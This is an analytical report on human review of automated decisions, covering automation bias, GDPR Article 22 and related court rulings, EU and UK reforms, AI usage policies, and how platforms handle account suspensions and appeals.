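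How carefully reviewers check also depends on how many errors they expect. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with language models as the reviewers, so the result may not apply to people. When told that 3 per cent of drafts contained an error, though the true figure was 30 per cent, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they knew the true figure, they always looked something up. Across the experiment, the models corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it.

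Reviewers also need real authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling them plainly that they may override the system, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers, as it could if their employer judged them by the number of cases they finish. A quota of overrides would be a mistake, because if the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 per cent of the time. Some official guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the human isn't really deciding.

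New evidence probably helps most, because it can make a reviewer more likely to reverse wrong results without making them more likely to reverse right ones. A moderator who can read the login records may discover that a hacker wrote the post, while one who sees only the post and the score the software used can do little except guess differently. A little new information can be enough. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) analysed peer reviews from a machine-learning conference to see how human opinions improved an AI's assessments of papers. Adding human opinions on two well-chosen aspects of each paper achieved 86 to 94 per cent of the improvement in predicting other reviewers' scores that came from adding opinions on all ten.

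AI can also help reviewers find evidence by giving them citations they can check, rather than only a recommendation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt. People who checked whether such cases met the legal requirements were 5.3 percentage points more accurate when an AI assistant gave them citations to the documents, and they took 24 to 34 per cent less time on most requirements.

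Finally, reviewers need to learn whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they got no feedback on their decisions or the AI's, and wanted better guidance on when to override it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests including cases with known mistakes in reviewers' training. Later, the organisation can investigate a random sample of their past decisions in depth and tell them the results. The sample has to include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, because overrides show only how often the reviewer was wrong to disagree.

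## What counts as an automated decision in law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation that can point to a person's part in a decision may escape those restrictions, including the duty to let people contest the result, even if that person confirms almost everything the software proposes. Courts and regulators therefore have to settle how much the person must do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

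### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France passed one of the first laws on automated decisions in January 1978. It barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law did not otherwise limit how much weight a company gave the profile. It also gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

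The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article covered decisions that significantly affected someone and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. When the European Commission explained its draft in 1992, it warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. The Directive did little about this problem, known as automation bias, because a decision did not rest solely on automated processing if a person took part, even one who gave the computer's result too much weight.

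The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018 and kept the word "solely". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

### The elements of Article 22

In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained what "solely" means in Article 22. An organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The person reviewing a decision has to have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

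A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a contract or refusing a benefit they are legally entitled to. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the guidelines mention effects that are prolonged or permanent, exclude people, or seriously change their circumstances or choices. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Closing Camille Hanson's accounts would probably qualify, since her business depended on them, while choosing which advertisement to show her usually would not.

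An organisation may still leave such a decision to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

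Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person must take part in the original decision unless an exception applies. If one does, the software can decide alone, and a person gets involved only if the decision subject asks. The wider the exceptions, the more often the GDPR guarantees only an appeal to a human.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for them. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

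Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 2014. It considered that a score was not an automated decision if it merely helped a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

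The judges wanted to close a gap in people's protection. A lender that buys a score can't explain how the agency calculated it. The agency can, but it would not have to if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody complains.

It did not say what counts as "strongly". Counting how often reviewers agree with the score won't settle this, since even a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate score. Changing the score to see whether the reviewer's answer also changes would be more informative. A bank could mix a few files with deliberately wrong scores in with the real ones, and stop any decision on them from taking effect. If reviewers close the account whenever the score is high, whatever else is in the file, the score effectively determines the decision.

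The Court ruled on the duty to explain in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer spent years trying to learn why. The Court held that the credit agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how.

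Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, and neither would describing every step in the calculation, if the customer couldn't understand it. The judges suggested that an organisation might explain how much different data would have changed the result. Given Huang and Grote's doubts about such explanations, the duty to identify the data is probably more useful to someone looking for an error.

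The credit agency could not refuse to explain just by claiming trade secrets either. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs its interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

### A bank that closes an account

Suppose a bank buys a fraud score from another company and uses it to close customers' accounts. Closing an account ends a contract, so it has a legal effect. Whether Article 22 applies depends on what the bank's staff do with the score.

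| What happens after a high score | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Software closes the account | The bank has made a solely automated decision |
| An employee confirms the closure without opening the file | Still solely automated, because the review is a token one |
| An employee reads the file but almost always follows the score | The score itself probably counts as a decision by its producer, and the bank's position is less certain |
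| An employee investigates, hears from the customer and often disagrees with the score | Probably not an automated decision |

In the third arrangement, the customer may be able to demand an explanation from a company she has never heard of. This is odd, but the company knows how it calculated the score. If the bank had built the model itself, it could explain the score, so the gap that worried the Court would not exist. The question would then be whether the bank employee's review was genuine.

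Even in the first arrangement, the bank might be allowed to automate the closure. It could argue that the contract makes this necessary, or rely on a national fraud law. The customer could then insist that a person hear her side, though perhaps only after her payments had stopped.

She may also get a poor explanation. The bank can argue that revealing details of its model would help criminals, and anti-money-laundering laws forbid it from telling customers about some suspicions. The bank therefore has its best excuse for withholding reasons when it suspects fraud, even though an honest customer whom the software has mistaken for a fraudster strongly needs them.

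### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal listed the conditions under which an organisation may automate a decision, whereas the current article begins with a person's right. It kept the three exceptions but would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

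Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't necessary for a contract if a less intrusive method would also be effective. People can make almost any decision if an organisation hires enough of them, so on a strict reading the contract exception would rarely apply. The Commission's reading would have let a bank automate most decisions about its customers and keep staff for those who object.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a joint opinion of 11 February 2026, which the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises, the EU's data protection regulators strongly opposed a new definition of personal data. But on automated decisions, they asked only for clarifications that would make the changes "meaningful and legally sound".

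The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first dropped the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed its removal from their early 2026 text and urged them not to reopen the matter, but they did within weeks. The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but puts part of the Commission's idea in a recital. Recitals are introductory passages that guide how courts read a law but create no rules of their own. Under this one, an organisation relying on the contract exception would not have to show that only software could make the decision.

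The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, kept that explanation. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) criticises the Council from the opposite side to EDRi, complaining that it "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. His description seems fair for Article 22, but a court would probably give the recital some weight, which would help companies most under the contract exception.

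The Council agreed its final mandate on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but not Article 22. The June draft is therefore good evidence of the approach the governments favoured, but not of the exact wording they agreed.

Parliament had no agreed position at that point, and negotiations between the two institutions can't begin without one. Its committees' draft report, published in June, suggests that Parliament may keep strong protection. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. The draft report could still change a great deal. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than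 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in Parliament's largest group led it to pause the talks. The current Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

Another part of the package could matter as much to people challenging a decision. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request for personal data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. A customer who wants to know why her bank closed her account, so that she can sue, might be refused on that ground. The regulators objected to defining abuse by a person's purpose, and the Council's drafts would instead require the organisation to show that the person had an abusive intention.

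According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights.

### Duties that apply even when a person decides

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, avoids some of the difficulty with "solely" because its duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, dismissal and credit scoring, and the main duties cover systems that advise a person as well as those that decide.

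Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their results, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Designers can't remove this bias, but they can at least avoid screens that make approval the easiest choice.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer who bought a well-designed screening tool but gave its recruiters ten seconds per applicant would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement. Organisations must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

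Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the organisation to explain the part AI played in it and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and it applies even when a human signs off on the decision. A job applicant rejected on a model's recommendation could therefore ask the recruiter for an explanation even if Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply, but Article 86 doesn't give the applicant a right to have the decision reversed.

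The list includes credit scoring but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from that entry, so the bank in the example would probably not owe its customer an explanation under Article 86. The list also omits ordinary moderation of social media accounts. The Digital Services Act covers platforms separately and forbids them to decide users' complaints solely by automated means.

These protections have also been delayed. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the date for the listed uses is now 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that negotiators informally agreed in May to change the timetable, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the governments gave final approval in late June. Article 86 depends on the same list,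 so people can't count on its right to an explanation before December 2027.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced most of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can generally automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. Restrictions like the old ones still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

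The safeguards are much like those in the EU. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The main difference is that Article 22 forbids automated decisions by default, whereas the British law usually permits them and lets people object.

The Act also gives a clearer definition of a solely automated decision, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this has to consider how far the decision rested on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. Such regulations could give companies certainty, although a minister under pressure to help business could set the standard low.

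A British bank could therefore close an account on its own fraud score more easily than a German one, but it couldn't rely on the Act's new list of "recognised legitimate interests" to do so. These interests, which include preventing crime, spare an organisation from weighing its interests against the customer's, but an organisation that relies on them can't make a significant decision solely by automated means. The bank would have to do the weighing or find another legal basis.

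The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gives a practical test in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it first wrote before the reform. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its results, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition protects a careful reviewer whose software is very accurate, and it gives the organisation a reason to record what the reviewer looked at.

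### Conditions set by AI developers

Companies that sell AI models add their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including employment, education, housing, insurance and credit. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm people's rights in similar areas.

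Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional in the field to review decisions in high-risk areas such as law, finance, insurance and employment before the customer finalises them. The requirement also covers advice and recommendations, but it applies only where the output reaches consumers, not where businesses deal with one another.

An analyst who monitors a lender's error rates supervises its system without reviewing any applicant's case, so the lender might satisfy Google's wording but not OpenAI's. A lender using Claude would need a qualified person to look at each refusal. None of the three policies lists closing social media accounts as a sensitive area.

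The policies are also hard to use for the people being decided about. They are contract terms between a developer and its customer, so a rejected applicant normally can't enforce them and may not know which model the employer used. The developer can suspend a customer that breaks them, but seldom sees what happens after the model returns its answer. A policy that requires review therefore protects people mainly when the customer already intends to comply.

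### Whether the rules invite token reviewers

The token review that Green warned of is tempting because it takes much less time than examining each case carefully. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts. An employee who spends 20 seconds confirming each closure needs about 56 hours, while spending 15 minutes on each would take 2,500 hours. If software closed the accounts and one customer in five appealed, spending 15 minutes on each appeal would take 500 hours.

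If the 20-second check puts the company outside Article 22, the cheapest arrangement is also the least regulated. Article 22 is meant to protect people from automated decisions, but it would then encourage the company to use a reviewer who can't help them. The company would have less reason to offer the careful appeals, even though most wrongly banned customers would get more from them.

Supporters of the rules argue that companies cannot avoid them by adding token human review. European regulators have rejected token involvement since at least 2018, and British law now requires human involvement to be meaningful. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself count as an automated decision even when a person signs the final letter. An Amsterdam appeal court did not take Uber's claims about human review at face value. A company that relies on 20-second checks risks a finding that it has made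 thousands of unlawful decisions, and breaches of people's rights under the GDPR can lead to fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

This is a good answer on what the law means but a weaker one on what companies will do. A customer who receives a letter mentioning "specialist review" can't see that the review took 20 seconds. The company's records come out only after someone brings a case or opens an investigation. Regulators could make compliance more likely by routinely asking for review times, reviewers' reasons, and the results of tests in which reviewers are given wrong scores. The GDPR already makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply.

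Lawmakers could also weaken the incentive to add a token reviewer by giving people the same right to get reasons for a decision and challenge it, whether a person or software made it. The AI Act partly does this through its right to an explanation, and several American states have written rules for hiring tools that also cover software that only assists a human decision-maker. Extending these rights would create more work for organisations whose staff already decide carefully, but an employee who has examined a case properly should be able to explain the result without much trouble.

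## Suspended accounts and appeals on online platforms

Giving every suspended user the right to an explanation and an appeal to a person would create a great deal of work for online platforms, some of which have billions of users. The amount of work depends less on the number of users than on how many accounts a platform suspends, how many people appeal and how long each appeal takes.

### How many reviewers the appeals would need

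Suppose a platform has a billion accounts, and one million of them break its rules. Over a year, its classifier flags 99 per cent of the rule-breakers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, and the platform suspends every account it flags. That makes 990,000 correct suspensions and 999,000 wrong ones. Just over half of the suspensions are wrong, despite the classifier's low error rate, because innocent users vastly outnumber rule-breakers.

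If all the innocent users appeal and half of the rule-breakers do, the platform receives 1,494,000 appeals. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 249,000 hours, or about 125 people working 2,000 hours a year. If each reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the total is $12.5 million. Meta's revenue last year was $201 billion, according to Wallace, so a company of its size would spend about 0.006 per cent of its revenue on reviewers.

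The reviewers would not have to be especially accurate. Two-thirds of these appeals are justified, so the platform would reduce its total number of mistakes even by accepting every appeal. Reviewers who decided nine in ten appeals correctly would restore 899,100 innocent accounts and 49,500 guilty ones. If the platform had someone spend ten minutes on every suspension, including those that nobody appealed, it would need about 166 reviewers, only 41 more than for appeals alone.

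The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of innocent accounts, the platform would need only about 50 reviewers for the appeals, but just one appeal in six would be justified. If a spammer created ten million fake accounts and used software to appeal for half of them, the platform would need another 417 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each appeal.

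Real platforms receive many more appeals than this, mostly because people can also appeal when a platform removes a post or shows it to fewer people. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 13,750 people a year. Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators worldwide in 2024, so platforms could afford human review of suspensions. The harder problem is keeping out appeals that waste reviewers' time.

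The platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the contested decisions, or nearly 50 million. That total doesn't show how often a person reviewed the appeal, or how often an appeal restored an account.

### What companies say and what users can see

Since March 2026, Meta's policy has been that people make the final decision on appeals against closed accounts. That September, Jasmine Ault, who works in marketing in Toronto, found that Meta had shut down her Instagram accounts and her 20-year-old Facebook profile. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, Meta told her within minutes of her appeal that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. She paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed would get her human support, but got another chatbot. She suspects that someone had tried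 to hack her account, but Meta never told her which rule her Facebook profile had broken.

A person could have rejected her appeal in a few seconds, so this doesn't prove that Meta ignored its own policy. Users can't see who made the decision, only how long the reply took and whether it mentions anything they wrote. A slow reply is also weak evidence of human review, because Camille Hanson waited a week for what seems to have been an automated rejection.

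YouTube creators made a similar complaint in November 2025, after the company terminated their channels and quickly rejected their appeals. The speed of a rejection is better evidence of how thorough the review was than of who did it. Nobody can watch a channel's videos in two minutes, so an appeal that depends on their content has barely been reviewed if it is answered that fast, even if a person sent the answer.

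Contact with staff doesn't guarantee a review either. One user wrote in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that a supervisor on Meta's support team repeatedly sent only template replies, and that Meta then blocked the user from responding. This was one of more than 750 eligible comments the Board received when it considered its first account ban. Many people wrote that they couldn't appeal or never learned why they were banned. Others said they had lost their accounts after strangers took them over. The commenters chose to write in, and some may have broken the rules, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are.

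Meta investigated the bans on Hanson's account and four others after the New York Times asked about them. It concluded that two of the bans were mistakes, hackers had caused the violations on two other accounts, and the fifth ban was justified, 凤凰网科技 reports. Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, got his account back but lost it again a few weeks later over an alleged copyright violation. Meta restored it again shortly after the newspaper asked about the new ban.

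On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". Many developers had suspected a connection with Noah's use of Google's AI tools, but the company denied this and blamed software that looks for signs of hijacking. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

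These cases show that companies can find out what went wrong with an individual account when they want to. They seem to do so most readily for people who can reach a journalist, a large audience or an employee. A general right to human review would at least distribute that attention more fairly.

### Meta's claims about errors

Meta argues that its new AI tools treat users better than human reviewers do. It says its language models make 13 per cent fewer errors than reviewers and catch 10 per cent more violations. Wallace reports that the company aims to automate at least 90 per cent of reviews for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. In The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, an insider objects that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that oversight is too limited for such a rapid change.

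If reviewers are wrong 10 per cent of the time, models that make 13 per cent fewer errors are wrong 8.7 per cent of the time. This is a real improvement, but it does not remove the need for appeals. In the invented example, 13 per cent fewer wrongful suspensions would still leave about 869,000.

Meta says that before using a model, it checks for errors by comparing the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible test of whether a post breaks a rule, but it doesn't reliably show whether the account holder or a hacker posted it unless the reviewers investigate that too. Meta's figures cover enforcement of its content rules, so they don't show that a model would handle appeals against account closures better than a person.

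Other error rates are difficult to compare because companies calculate them from different totals. SmarterArticles quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. Meta has since reported that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 per cent of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Both figures could be true. If users post a billion items and a platform removes five million, 500,000 of them wrongly, 10 per cent of its removals are mistakes but it has wrongly removed only 0.05 per cent of all posts. The share of removals that are mistakes is more useful to someone deciding whether to appeal.

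Averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a brief period in late 2025. An appeals department that can handle a normal week may therefore fall far behind when users most need it.

### Whether every complaint needs a person

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform about almost any moderation decision, from hiding a comment to closing an account. Under Article 20, the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that neither the law nor its own rules justified it. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means".

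Legal scholars disagree about whether this requires a person to consider each complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that it doesn't, because someone can supervise a process without examining every case. An introductory passage of the law, recital 58, also describes complaint-handling systems, rather than individual complaints, as "subject to human review where automated means are used".

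The opposing argument is based on the word "solely". If software rejects Hanson's complaint and nobody looks at it, the platform seems to have decided that complaint solely by automated means, even if an expert checks the software's error rate every month. This seems the more natural reading, though it makes the reference to supervision rather odd, since an employee who decides a complaint is doing more than supervising.

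Griffin and Stallman also have practical reasons for their view. Moderators already work quickly for low pay, and sending them every complaint would probably make them approve more of the software's decisions without thinking. They don't believe that having a badly treated worker glance at a post serves anyone's dignity. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid staff who study representative samples of decisions and correct the software's recurring mistakes.

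The dispute matters less for closed accounts, because Griffin and Stallman think that someone who completely loses access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a person and have a real exchange with them. They would allow narrow exceptions, such as spam and duplicate accounts. On either reading, a person should have considered Hanson's appeal. The main disagreement is over complaints about individual posts and comments, which are far more numerous.

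### Letting users explain themselves

Human review is more likely to help if users can supply new evidence. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaking its duty to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

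Athenia Rodney would have needed to do that. Before her ban, Meta had warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore while she was living in Atlanta. A reviewer who saw only the offending material would not have known this.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to make it simpler to report illegal content and challenge its decisions. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. An easier form will probably bring in more complaints, so the change will help users only if Meta has the staff or software to consider them.

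In June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban on an account used to threaten a journalist, but it criticised how Meta closes accounts in general. According to one Meta page, users may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes; according to another, after ten. The Board also found that Meta's reviewers have no clear framework for deciding when a single violation is bad enough for a permanent ban, so two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts. An appeal to a second person would not fix this, because that person would be applying the same unclear rule.

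The Board asked platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases but did not ask for it in every appeal. Its charter doesn't let people bring it complaints about lost accounts, so Meta had to refer this case. Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the Board's recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

### Appeals outside the platform

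Meta told Hanson that she couldn't request another review. Since she runs her business from Portugal, she could in principle have taken the dispute to an independent body. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act gives people in the EU access to such bodies, which national regulators certify. Their decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform has to engage with the body in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit organisation in Dublin, is one of these bodies. It began with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board. It charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides and is free for users. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the post or other material behind the platform's decision. Its staff then judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

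Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) and *Transparency Report* (2026) give the results for its first two reporting periods. The periods overlap, so their totals can't simply be added together.

| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 23% | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 25% | 17% |
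| Overturned by default | 52% | 72% |
| Share overturned when the centre saw the content | about 52% | 59% |

The centre overturned 77 per cent of decisions in the first period and 88 per cent in the second, counting defaults. Those figures reflect the platforms' cooperation more than their accuracy. The last row, which includes cases where a user wanted someone else's post removed, is better evidence of mistakes. In the second period, the centre overturned 63 per cent of decisions to leave a post up and 52 per cent of decisions to take one down, so the platforms made many mistakes in both directions.

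There is much less evidence on suspended accounts. By March 2026, the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms had sent the relevant content in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of those. Platforms may have found it easiest to send content when one clearly offensive post had led to the ban. If so, wrongful suspensions would be more common among the remaining disputes. Even if the centre had decided 150 cases on the merits, the share of wrongful suspensions among the 5,000 could be anywhere from about 1 to 98 per cent.

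Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the content, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. YouTube sent nothing during the first period but began to cooperate later. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that YouTube strongly disputed the centre's findings, saying the centre had not reviewed all the flagged content. This is a fair objection to treating defaults as proof of error, but YouTube could have resolved it by sending the content.

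A default decision may also do little for the user. Meta had carried out about half of the adverse decisions from the first period for which it told the centre its response. In the second period, the centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, a long time for a business to go without its customers. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child abuse material, so it could not have helped someone with Rodney's problem even in the EU.

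### The platforms' case

Platforms have good reasons to suspend some accounts before a person reviews them. A scammer can take money from many people in a week, and a rule that kept accounts open until an appeal ended would give every scammer a reason to appeal. In the invented example, such a rule would leave 495,000 rule-breakers active while their appeals were pending.

Regulators are also pressing platforms to act faster. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which people in the EU had seen billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission criticised Meta for doing too little to detect the fake accounts that post these advertisements. A company that becomes more cautious about closing accounts could easily make this problem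 worse.

Scammers can also exploit appeals by using a language model to write thousands of different, plausible explanations. Detailed reasons for each suspension would help them avoid detection next time. Human reviewers might handle these appeals worse than software, because each reviewer sees only a few of them, while software can detect that 10,000 accounts came from the same network.

These arguments are convincing for suspensions but less so for appeals. A platform can suspend a suspected scammer at once and still have a person review the case afterwards. It can group appeals from accounts that were created together and have a person examine each group before rejecting it. It can also review appeals from long-established accounts first, since a scammer can't easily fake a profile with 20 years of photographs, although they could steal one.

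Even the best fraud detection makes mistakes. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting and sharing. The next day it said that its security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. The software may have correctly detected unusual activity, but a person still had to determine that it didn't justify suspending the account.

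### Penalties that do less damage

Even if their appeal decisions didn't improve, platforms could reduce the harm of wrongful suspensions by letting suspended users download their own content, such as photographs and contacts. Many people who wrote to the Oversight Board complained that they couldn't do this. A platform could still stop a suspected rule-breaker from posting or sending messages. Ault would then have kept her memories and her portfolio while she argued with Meta. The platform would need to confirm that the person downloading the data was the owner and block access to illegal material.

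Meta could also use milder penalties. It told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops users from broadcasting live, which many of them never do. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a fixed period, so the owner can look but not post. This would be a more useful warning and would do far less damage than a ban if imposed by mistake.

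Companies that run several services could limit a suspension to the service where the problem arose. Ed Andersen, a developer, wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, and that this stopped his income from advertising and YouTube. He argued that Google should block individual services instead of entire accounts. Google says it already does this when people misuse its Gemini models. A suspected hijacking is harder to contain, though, because an intruder who can read someone's email can reset their other passwords.

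Some mistakes can be corrected without a human reviewer. After Noah's suspension, Google announced that it would let more people recover their accounts by confirming a code sent to their phones. If 60 per cent of the innocent users in the invented example could do this, appeals would fall from 1,494,000 to 894,600, and 75 reviewers could handle them. Such a check would not help Hanson, because Meta had accused her of fraud and never doubted her identity.

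A platform could let software suspend accounts for a limited time but require a person to approve any permanent closure, whether or not the owner had appealed. This would protect users who never see the suspension notice or can't manage the appeal form. Spam networks would need an exception, and the platform would have to publish how often it used that exception. Otherwise, it might classify most of its closures as spam.

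Users who appeal also need to know what they are accused of. The commenter who received only template replies asked the Board to make Meta cite the content, the date and the policy section whenever it permanently closes an account. Scammers would usually learn little from this, since they already know what they posted. When the evidence is a pattern of logins or payments, a platform has better reason to be vague with the user, but also a stronger duty to show the details to someone independent.

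### Measuring whether human review helps

Publishing reversal rates would be a good start, if platforms separated closed accounts from removed posts and human decisions from automated ones. But a low reversal rate could mean that the original decisions were good or that reviewers rejected valid appeals. If regulators treated a low rate as a success, platforms could lower theirs by rejecting more appeals.

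A better test would be to investigate a random sample of closed accounts thoroughly, including those whose owners never appealed. About 1,800 accounts would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 5 per cent to within one percentage point. If each investigation took an hour, one person could do the work in a year.

A platform could test whether people improve appeal decisions by randomly assigning several thousand appeals to a model, to a person, or to a person who sees the model's answer. Investigators who didn't know which group a case came from would then judge the decisions. The platform should also record how long each review took, what evidence the reviewer saw, and how many of the restored accounts broke the rules again. If the model restored more innocent users without readmitting more scammers, platforms would need a reason other than accuracy to keep human appeals. If people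 did better only when they saw new evidence, platforms would have reason to spend money on collecting it.

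## Dismissing workers and closing their accounts

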